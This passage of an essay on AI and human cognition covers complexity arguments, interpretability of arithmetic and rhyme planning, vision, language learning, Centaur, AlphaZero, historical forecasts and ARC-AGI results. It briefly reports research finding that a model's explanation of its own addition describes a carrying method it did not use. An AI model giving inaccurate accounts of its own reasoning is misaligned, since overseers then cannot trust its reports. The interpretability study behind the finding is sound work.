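The problem is the step from Hirahara's strings to human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that a method could work on human behaviour and fail on the strings. The proof needs a method that can learn from almost any source of data that a computer can sample quickly, but human behaviour is a single, highly structured source. For instance, someone predicting human chess moves can rule out nearly everything in advance because people mostly follow the rules.

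Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning those labels is intractable, yet a neural network learned to classify the photographs well in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to sort pictures into bright and dark, which is easy, so something must be wrong with the argument.

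Worst-case results often mislead in this way. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes an older theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with only two hidden units and one output. They proved that deciding whether any weights let this network classify a set of examples correctly is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights, because the cases they meet are not the worst ones.

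Defenders of van Rooij's proof could try to repair it by finding some human behaviour that is equally hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so well that nobody can learn the rule from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper for such work. If the data include what they write down, learning may become easy, and if someone deliberately removes the written work, the problem is no longer a natural one. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is feasible to learn.

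Allowing any learning method creates a further difficulty, because one allowed method already contains the right program for human behaviour and outputs it without looking at the data. This method is very fast, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that such a program exists. Nobody knows how to write that program, but that is a different obstacle from the one in the theorem. Children are a less extreme case, since they start with helpful biases and learn much of their behaviour from other people. If they can learn this behaviour only because evolution gave them most of what they need, then a good starting point makes the problem manageable.

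Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. This counts against the broader claim by van Rooij and colleagues that the creation of minds cannot be automated, but not against the theorem, because evolution had no sample of human behaviour to copy.

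### What the models of 2026 add

No model's performance could refute the theorem as mathematics, because the theorem concerns how the required computation grows across a very wide class of problems, and a model can succeed on some of them and fail on the rest. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude is also the wrong kind of evidence, because Ingenia's task is to behave as people do, and no person had proved the hypothesis without AI.

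Conversation is better evidence against what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem. They predicted that real systems would miss even its low standard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible replies of ten tokens. Even if a trillion of them were sensible, only about one random reply in $10^{35}$ would be. Today's models reply sensibly most of the time, including in conversations thousands of words long.

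Van Rooij and colleagues say that systems seem human-like only in lax tests, and that rigorous tests reveal differences. These differences matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use a model as a theory of the mind. But they don't show that the prediction holds, since a system could make mistakes constantly and still do better than chance. The models' success suggests that human conversation, at least, is not one of the hard cases in the proof. It leaves open whether the same is true of everything else people do, much of which never appears in text.

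Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not contradict Wolfram's claim that writing is computationally shallow. Van Rooij and colleagues allow the human program to be fast, and prove only that it would be hard to learn from examples. In Nim, for example, a rule may take seconds to apply, yet a program can play the game over and over without learning it.

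## Do machines that match people work the way people do?

The amount of computation a program needs does not show whether people do the task the same way. Conclusion 2, that they do, requires something close to strong equivalence, in which the steps match as well as the answers. Researchers can look for such a match more directly than Simon could, because they can inspect a network, change one part of it and see how the output changes. They have done this for only a few abilities, and simple arithmetic is among those they understand best.

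### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from October 2024, arrives at particular answers. They first trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's inner activity. Its units, called features, often stand for something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The team then mapped which features influenced which others.

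For 36 + 59, the model follows two routes at the same time and then joins them:

1. The rough route registers a number near 36 and another near 60, and concludes that the sum is near 92.
2. The exact route registers only that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It looks up this pair in a memorised table and concludes that the sum ends in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

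The team found no step in which the model carries a 1. But when they asked it how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned these two skills, adding and explaining addition, in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method.

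This is a reason to be cautious about the method Newell and Simon used. If they had compared the model's account with a student's, the two would have matched closely, but Newell and Simon would have learned nothing from the match about how the model adds.

The researchers changed the features to test whether they cause the model's answers. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 (1959 plus 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model gave the year as 1998.

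The tracing gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. It also covers only answers that the model gives immediately. A model that writes out its working can use the school method on the page, whatever happens inside it at each step.

### How people add

People don't share a single method that can be compared with the model's. Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, studied how 48 college students added two-digit numbers. The students worked in columns on 56% of the problems. When a sum required no carrying, students with high and low math anxiety both used columns 74% of the time. When they had to carry, as in 36 + 59, the figure fell to 50% for the less anxious students and 27% for the more anxious ones. Some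 students rounded instead, which for 36 + 59 would mean adding 36 and 60 and subtracting 1. Others pictured the sum written out on paper.

The model has something in common with these students, since many people also know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of brain activity during addition, supports the view that people also split the problem in two, handling tens and units separately and then combining them.

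People and machines differ more clearly in timing. Carrying raised the less anxious students' average time from 5.1 to 6.9 seconds, and the more anxious students' from 7.0 to 10.9. A language model that answers at once sends each sum through the same number of layers, whether or not a person would need to carry. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, found that adults add a list more easily when some of its numbers make a round sum, and that they choose the order of adding to take advantage of this.

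### Six months after August

Whether two processes match can depend on how closely we look. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to move round a circle, because it represents the months in one.

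Researchers copied part of a model's internal state from one problem into another. When they copied the state for "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it output 14. The same 28 units, about 0.2% of those in one part of one layer, did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. When the model named the wrong month, it had often found the right sum but converted it to a month incorrectly.

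A person who knows that August is the eighth month could take the same three steps. The resemblance disappears in how the model carries them out. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study, explains that the model represents a number by its position on several circles. The number 14 is at 0 on a circle of two, at 4 on a circle of five and at 4 on a circle of ten, and the model adds on each circle separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, likewise found that three mid-sized models add by rotating representations of numbers. People don't describe doing mental arithmetic this way, although they probably couldn't report it if they did.

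Feucht and colleagues did not test people, and their account of the model is incomplete. They could change its answers by moving the positions on the circles only when they made these signals ten times stronger than normal.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Devereaux objected that ChatGPT put words together without first having anything to say. But Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans ahead, at least in rhyming verse. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. The researchers could change how the line ended by suppressing those features and adding one for "green".

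Poets often choose a rhyme first too, so this is a resemblance in process, which could not have been established from the finished couplet. The resemblance is small, because the team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and choosing a final word involves much less than working out an argument about Rome.

### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

By the mid-2010s, neural networks were about as accurate as people on some tests of recognising objects in photographs. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased towards Texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

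Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared mistakes picture by picture. Suppose that a person and a network each get 80% of the pictures right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time by chance. The measure of shared mistakes is how far they exceed this, as a share of the most they could exceed it by:

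$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - 0.68}{1 - 0.68}$$

If they agree on 84% of the pictures, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The study found that people tended to make the same mistakes as other people, and networks the same mistakes as other networks. Agreement between people and networks was little better than chance, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

Later networks are closer to people. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), a follow-up by Geirhos's group, found that the best networks matched people on distorted pictures, and that their mistakes had become more like people's but were still clearly different. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a network with 22 billion weights went by shape 87% of the time.

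Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2023) doubt that such progress shows a shared process. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, they argue that most comparisons use ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture are correlated. A network that relies on texture can therefore predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. To find out which feature each relies on, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed, as psychologists do in experiments.

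*Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Configural Nature of Human Shape Perception* (2022), by Nicholas Baker and James Elder, suggests that people and neural networks use shape in different ways. Baker and Elder rearranged silhouettes of animals, disrupting the overall arrangement but keeping the local details. People became worse at recognising the animals, while the networks did about as well as before. Making the networks' training and design more like the brain's did not remove this difference.

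*Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Florian Mahner and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and a neural network picked the odd one out among three pictured objects. People's choices depended mostly on what the objects were, such as animals or tools, while the network's depended much more on how they looked. The network was an older type trained only to label pictures, so the result may not hold for today's models, which learn from text and pictures together.

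Defenders of networks as models of vision can reply that no rival theory starts from an actual photograph and predicts as much about how people respond to it. That is a good reason to keep working with networks, but it doesn't answer the objection of Bowers and colleagues, because the best available predictor can still work differently from human vision.

### Can a network learn language from what a child hears?

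Chomsky has long argued that children hear too little language, and too few examples of the crucial constructions, to work out grammar without inborn constraints. Ordinary language models are a poor test of this because they learn from far more words than any child hears. In 2023, researchers set up the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence. The contest also has a smaller category with a limit of 10 million words.

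The tests include pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The best entries in the first contest learned a lot of English grammar and did better on the tests than some models trained on trillions of words.

How researchers test a model can change how it compares with people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, which the models did not get. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

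In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the success of language models disproves the claim that grammar cannot be learned without inborn principles. These models start with no built-in rules of grammar and acquire grammar by predicting words.

The linguist Roni Katzir replied, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), that Chomsky's subject is how people acquire language, and a machine that acquires it in some other way leaves that question open. Katzir also pointed to constructions that people master and the models he tested did not. The BabyLM results answer part of this objection, because those models were trained on an amount of language closer to what a child receives. But the early contests let builders train their models on the same text as many times as they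 liked, and much of that text came from written sources, which two-year-olds don't read.

The experiments weaken one version of Chomsky's argument, that no general learner could learn much grammar from that many words. They don't show that children are general learners, because a child might have strong inborn constraints even if a network can learn without them.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky's second argument is directly about process. People seem unable to acquire some kinds of language naturally, such as those whose rules depend on counting words. In a 2023 essay for the *New York Times*, he and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. If so, they must learn differently from people.

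In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn impossible languages as easily as English. They created the impossible languages by altering a 100-million-word collection of English, then trained small GPT-2-type networks on each. Some of the languages scrambled or reversed the word order. In another, the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural came exactly four words after the verb. The networks learned ordinary English more easily than the impossible languages, and did worst on the most thoroughly scrambled ones.

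This result counts against the claim that the networks learn anything equally well. It is weaker evidence that the networks share human constraints, because any learner that relies on nearby words will struggle with scrambled text. The gap was also much smaller for the counting rule, which is closer to what Chomsky meant.

Two studies from 2025 extended the test beyond English, with different results. In *Anything Goes?*, Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained similar networks on 12 languages. The networks could mostly distinguish a real language from its impossible versions, but could not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Yang and colleagues concluded that the networks have some human-like biases, but weaker than ours. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Imry Ziv, Katzir and colleagues used a wider set of languages and alterations, and in most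 cases their networks learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

The teams disagree partly because they chose different alterations, and there is no agreed list of impossible languages. Researchers also can't make the comparison fair by raising children on the invented languages. All these networks are tiny by current standards.

### What it means to predict a brain

Language models can also predict brain activity. Researchers record brain activity while people read sentences, give the same sentences to a model, and fit a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers to the recordings. They then test the weights on new sentences. *The Neural Architecture of Language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) compared 43 models this way. For one set of recordings, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that was not noise.

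Two systems can pass this test because they carry the same information, even if they use it differently. That information may also be simpler than it seems. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the recordings. Some earlier studies had tested the weights on sentences from the same passages they had used to fit them. Brain activity changes slowly, so moments close together look alike. In such tests, a signal that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than a language model did. When the test sentences came from separate passages, the length and position of sentences and the meanings of individual words accounted for much of the model's remaining success at prediction.

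Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) supplied better evidence by testing a risky prediction. In *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models*, they used a model fitted to brain recordings from five readers to choose new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. The sentences had those effects in people whose recordings had not been used to fit the model, which makes it hard to dismiss the match as an accident of one set of recordings. The result shows that the model captures properties of sentences that affect the language areas' responses, but it leaves open how those areas process the sentences.

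### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to match people across many tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of the model that adds months. They used written records of 160 psychology experiments, mostly on learning and decision-making, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The training adjusted only a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's.

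The team held back a tenth of the participants and asked how much probability Centaur gave to each choice they made. Its average score, the negative logarithm of that probability, was 0.44, where lower is better. The original Llama scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had built for particular experiments averaged 0.56. Turned back into probabilities, these are

$$e^{-0.44} \approx 64\%, \qquad e^{-0.58} \approx 56\%, \qquad e^{-0.56} \approx 57\%$$

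for a typical choice. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

Centaur could also make predictions for some tasks that differed from those in its training. It had trained on a well-known task in which people choose spaceships that fly to planets with treasure, and it still predicted people's choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. It also did better than Llama on a test of logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately left out of its training. Centaur helped to predict how long people took to respond as well, and response times are closer to the kind of evidence that Pylyshyn wanted.

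### Predicting a choice and making one

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person picks the left of two slot machines 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the right one 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the program plays by itself, it will never switch machines, even when its machine stops paying.

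Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a task of this kind. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, though the choices came from a simple learning program rather than people. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. They also gave it the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training and requires discovering a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur kept to the old rule, and lost track of the right one, much more often than people do.

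Binz and colleagues had found a closer match to people in their own simulations. In a task where people explore more when they have more turns left, Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how often Centaur chose the better option on each turn, and they did not find the human pattern. A model can therefore match people on one measure of behaviour but not on another.

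O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics noted Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. Simon regarded the short-term memory limit of about seven items as one of the few fixed facts about human thinking, so a model without that limit lacks the structure he was looking for.

### Does Centaur follow the instructions?

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of four of the tasks on which Centaur did best. One version removed the instructions, another replaced them with an order to answer J every time, and a third left only the list of earlier choices. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two in the third. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a person's tendency to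 repeat or alternate, and does not really understand the tasks.

The order to answer J is a less decisive test than it appears, because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do, and the record it was given showed a participant who kept choosing other letters. Anyone predicting from that record should have concluded that the participant was ignoring the order. The version with only the choices is harder to dismiss, because people could not have done the task without knowing what it was. Even so, Centaur did better with the full text than with any altered version, so it was using some of what had been removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute gave a similar assessment in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, saying that four tasks could not refute the whole approach but did shift the burden of proof.

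Other critics object in principle. The psychologist Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur does the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about a participant. The participant was trying to win points or remember a list, so predicting their behaviour well does not by itself show that Centaur did what they did.

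In the spaceship task, some people repeat a choice that was rewarded, while others work out which ship usually flies to which planet and plan accordingly. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the human mixture of these strategies, including the less effective one, but objects that the model has no explicit mechanism for planning. Training might have produced a hidden one, as it produced an adding mechanism in Llama. To find out, researchers would have to examine Centaur's internal workings, as Binz and colleagues recommend.

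Centaur may be more useful for finding theories than as a theory itself. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) let AI agents design experiments about choosing between two products, run them on Centaur and revise their theories over 25 rounds. The two resulting theories predicted real people's choices in ten experiments with average squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two standard theories. Theories found by running the same procedure on people did slightly better, at 0.018.

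The better of the two theories proposes that people compare the products on the most reliable rating first, stop if the difference is large enough, and otherwise weigh all the ratings together. Researchers could test whether people take these steps by timing them or tracking their eyes, but so far they have tested the theory only on what people choose. The task was also close to ones Centaur was trained on, and Jagadish and colleagues advise switching to human participants when a task is not close to the training tasks.

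### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (Thomas McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found many human concepts in its network, such as king safety and the value of the pieces. AlphaZero had developed some of the same ideas as people independently, perhaps because these ideas help any player win.

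In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have. They compared the network's activity for lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with its activity for worse ones, and looked for directions that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples.

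Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first ones. The concepts often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage in a position where a human player would not consider it.

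The study suggests that AlphaZero's understanding of chess overlaps with people's and extends beyond it, and that people can learn some of what lies beyond their current understanding. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Even when players learn to find the same moves as AlphaZero, they may not find them the same way. AlphaZero examines tens of thousands of positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue did but far more than any grandmaster could.

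### Where the processes meet and where they part

The best evidence that machines and people work alike comes from what they represent. AlphaZero and grandmasters share many chess concepts, and language models track properties of sentences that matter to the brain. Machines and people also share some steps, such as choosing a rhyme in advance, but mostly in small parts of a task. Their processes clearly differ when a model adds two numbers at once, when the networks tested so far recognise an animal from its outline, and when Centaur remembers a list of digits. Experiments on learning a first language conflict, and nobody knows how closely machines resemble people there.

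We also don't know whether machines write essays or mathematical proofs the way people do, although these are the successes people most often use to draw conclusions about the human mind. Lindsey and colleagues can sometimes trace how a model chooses a single word or part of a word, but a 1,500-word essay contains about 2,000 such choices. How people do this work is no better understood. Psychologists can time a student carrying a 1 in addition, but they have no comparable account of how a historian arrives at a thesis or a mathematician at the idea for a proof.

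## Do successes on narrow tasks add up to a general ability?

A single success may come from a shortcut that works only for that task. Machines now match people at a great many tasks, but even many successes may not be steps towards general intelligence, an ability that carries over to new kinds of task. Around 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, noticed his colleagues assuming that each success was such a step and called this the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus took up the term, and in 2012 he compared the mistake to climbing a hill and concluding that anyone who kept going would reach the sky.

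### From the hill to the sky

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's description of the fallacy. Researchers assume that all their work has been "inching along a continuum" towards AI, and they therefore count even a trivial improvement as progress. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A program has succeeded at a small part of what people can do.
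2. That success lies on a continuum with general intelligence.
3. Every improvement therefore brings machines closer to general intelligence.
4. If researchers keep improving their programs, they will get there.

The program's success supports only step 1. Step 2 needs separate support, and even if it is true, it does not guarantee step 4. In 1965 Dreyfus asked whether AI's slowing progress was like approaching the speed of light, where each gain is harder than the last, or like climbing a tree to reach the moon. Speeds lie on a continuum, but a spaceship that keeps accelerating never reaches the speed of light.

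Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gave an example of how a measure of progress can mislead. A 20-word Russian sentence may have tens of thousands of possible English versions, because many of its words have several translations. Suppose that a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four. That leaves

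$$3^4 = 81$$

versions, so the program has eliminated more than 99% of them. But a random choice among the rest would be right only once in 81 times, and the four remaining words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the work to take many times as much effort as the first 80%.

Extrapolation is sound when there is reason to expect the same method to keep working and the measure of progress is close to the goal. Computer chess met both conditions for decades. Programs that looked further ahead won more games, faster chips let them look further ahead, and winning games was the goal.

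It also matters whether a method that could never produce general ability would have had the same success. Climbing a tree is no evidence that someone will reach the moon, because people who will never reach the moon can climb trees too. A success is better evidence if critics of the method said beforehand that the method could not achieve it.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel made a prediction of this kind about the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which little John finds the toy box he has been looking for. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that this pen was a playpen.

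The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they already know the rough sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which the story doesn't give. When colleagues asked why nobody could give a machine this knowledge, he answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

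He was right about the programs of the next few decades. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of similar puzzles. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine has to identify what "it" refers to. By 2019 the best neural language models solved about 90% of these puzzles. Today's models handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily. It probably appeared in their training text, but they can also handle new sentences of the same kind.

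Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong about what programs could ever do, but he was right that the programs of his time lacked knowledge of the world. Without it, the words around "pen" are not enough to settle its meaning. Nobody wrote the encyclopedia, but networks learned much of what it would have contained by being trained to predict text. Bar-Hillel (1962) came close to allowing for this, reporting a growing feeling that machine translation had reached an impasse and needed "a radical change in the whole approach". But in the same passage he said it was quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator, even for scientific texts.

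### How Dreyfus's forecasts turned out

Dreyfus also used his four classes of intelligent activity to forecast what digital computers could do. In 1965 he called the non-formal class "totally intractable" for them and thought they could handle go and chess only to a small extent.

| Ability | Forecast for digital computers | What happened | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Small progress | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | Search, with scoring rules that people designed |
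| Go | Small progress | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Neural networks combined with search |
| Translating natural language | None | Major online services switched to neural networks from 2016 | Neural networks |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | None | Networks matched people on some tests of photographs by the mid-2010s | Neural networks |

In the short term, Dreyfus's forecasts were better than those of the researchers he criticised. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years and had mainly learned how hard it was. But he set no time limit on his forecasts, and all four have failed.

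Dreyfus's defenders say that the successes came from a kind of machine he was not attacking. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) describes his target as the belief that intelligence consists of applying formal rules to discrete symbols, whereas today's networks learn from data. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had already described two rival schools of AI in their 1988 essay, one that used logic and another that used statistics and saw itself as "idealized, holistic neuroscience". In 1965 Dreyfus had also called for research on machines that process information less rigidly.

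The defence works fairly well for translation and pattern recognition but not for chess, because Deep Blue was a digital computer that followed explicit rules, the kind of machine Dreyfus said would get stuck. Even for the other abilities, the defence requires some revision of what he said. He wrote that progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", meaning non-digital ones. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, reads his criticisms as also applying to the perceptron, an early neural network of the 1950s. *The Metaphysics We Train* itself concedes that Dreyfus often doubted the engineering would ever work.

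So the defence works for his argument against rules but not for his forecasts. *The Metaphysics We Train* argues instead that current networks calculate which words are relevant to one another without caring about any of them. This criticism may be true, but it does not predict that a network will fail at any particular task, so no future success could count against it.

Dreyfus also made a mistake much like the one he criticised. He argued in 1965 that the difficulties at the time suggested "that the boundary is near". But early failure predicts the final outcome no better than early success does, unless there is a reason to think the obstacle will last.

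### How the optimists did

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics considered valuable. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. None of this had happened by 1967. The chess prediction came true 30 years late. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and the proofs of 2026 put the theorem prediction beyond dispute. The music prediction is hard to date because critics still disagree, and most psychological theories are still not programs.

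A year later Newell, Shaw and Simon said that reaching such goals required "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. This is a nearly pure example of the first-step fallacy. In 1960 their own chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

Others were just as wrong about dates. The computer scientist Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that within three years machines would prove interesting theorems about numbers. Simon said the same year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1961 Shannon expected something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years.

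Mitchell suggests that people make such mistakes partly because they judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard they find it themselves. Simon thought that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second needed to recognise your mother. The roboticist Hans Moravec believed almost the opposite, calling deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a billion years of evolved skill in perceiving and moving. If he was right, a machine can reason deliberately with almost none of that older skill, and a forecaster who has seen it play chess will badly underestimate how much it still lacks.

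More recent sceptics' predictions have not held up well either. Chauvet found a 30-year cycle in which early success led to philosophical criticism and then to difficulties or stagnation, with critiques in 1958, 1988 and from 2018, but no stagnation followed the third. Mitchell predicted in 2021 that AI's "springs and winters" would probably continue, and the next winter has not yet come. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether he was right depends on what "human level" means, but he was much closer than the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2018, whose median forecast gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2040–2060.

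The optimists were usually right that machines would do these things, but their dates were off by decades. Existing methods did stall, as the sceptics expected, though the sceptics were wrong to conclude that digital computers could never succeed. These track records don't help much in deciding whether today's successes amount to general intelligence. Deciding that requires a way to measure generality beyond counting the tasks a machine can do.

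### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed such a measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose that two players are equally good at a new board game, but one learned it from 50 games and the other from five million. They have the same skill, but the first acquired it far more efficiently. A third player might be just as good without any practice because a programmer had built in the winning moves. Much simplified, Chollet's measure for reaching a given level of skill is

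$$\text{intelligence} \sim \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

averaged over a range of tasks. Someone who gets a long way beyond what they already knew, with little practice, scores highly. On this view Deep Blue's victory says almost nothing about its intelligence, because nearly all its skill came from its designers and its hardware. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it.

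Chollet also designed a test, whose successors are now called ARC-AGI (short for artificial general intelligence). In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second (for example, fill in every closed shape), then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has a different rule, so memorised answers are little help. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the organisers of the second version reported that the 400 people they tested scored 66% on average, and that any five to ten people would together get all the answers.

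ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a game they have never seen. A machine beats the test if it needs no more actions than people do.

### From under 1% to 100%

Machines' scores on both tests rose extremely fast.

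| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | All leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

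"Standard" and "adapted" refer to the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between the scores as a reason to distrust the higher one.

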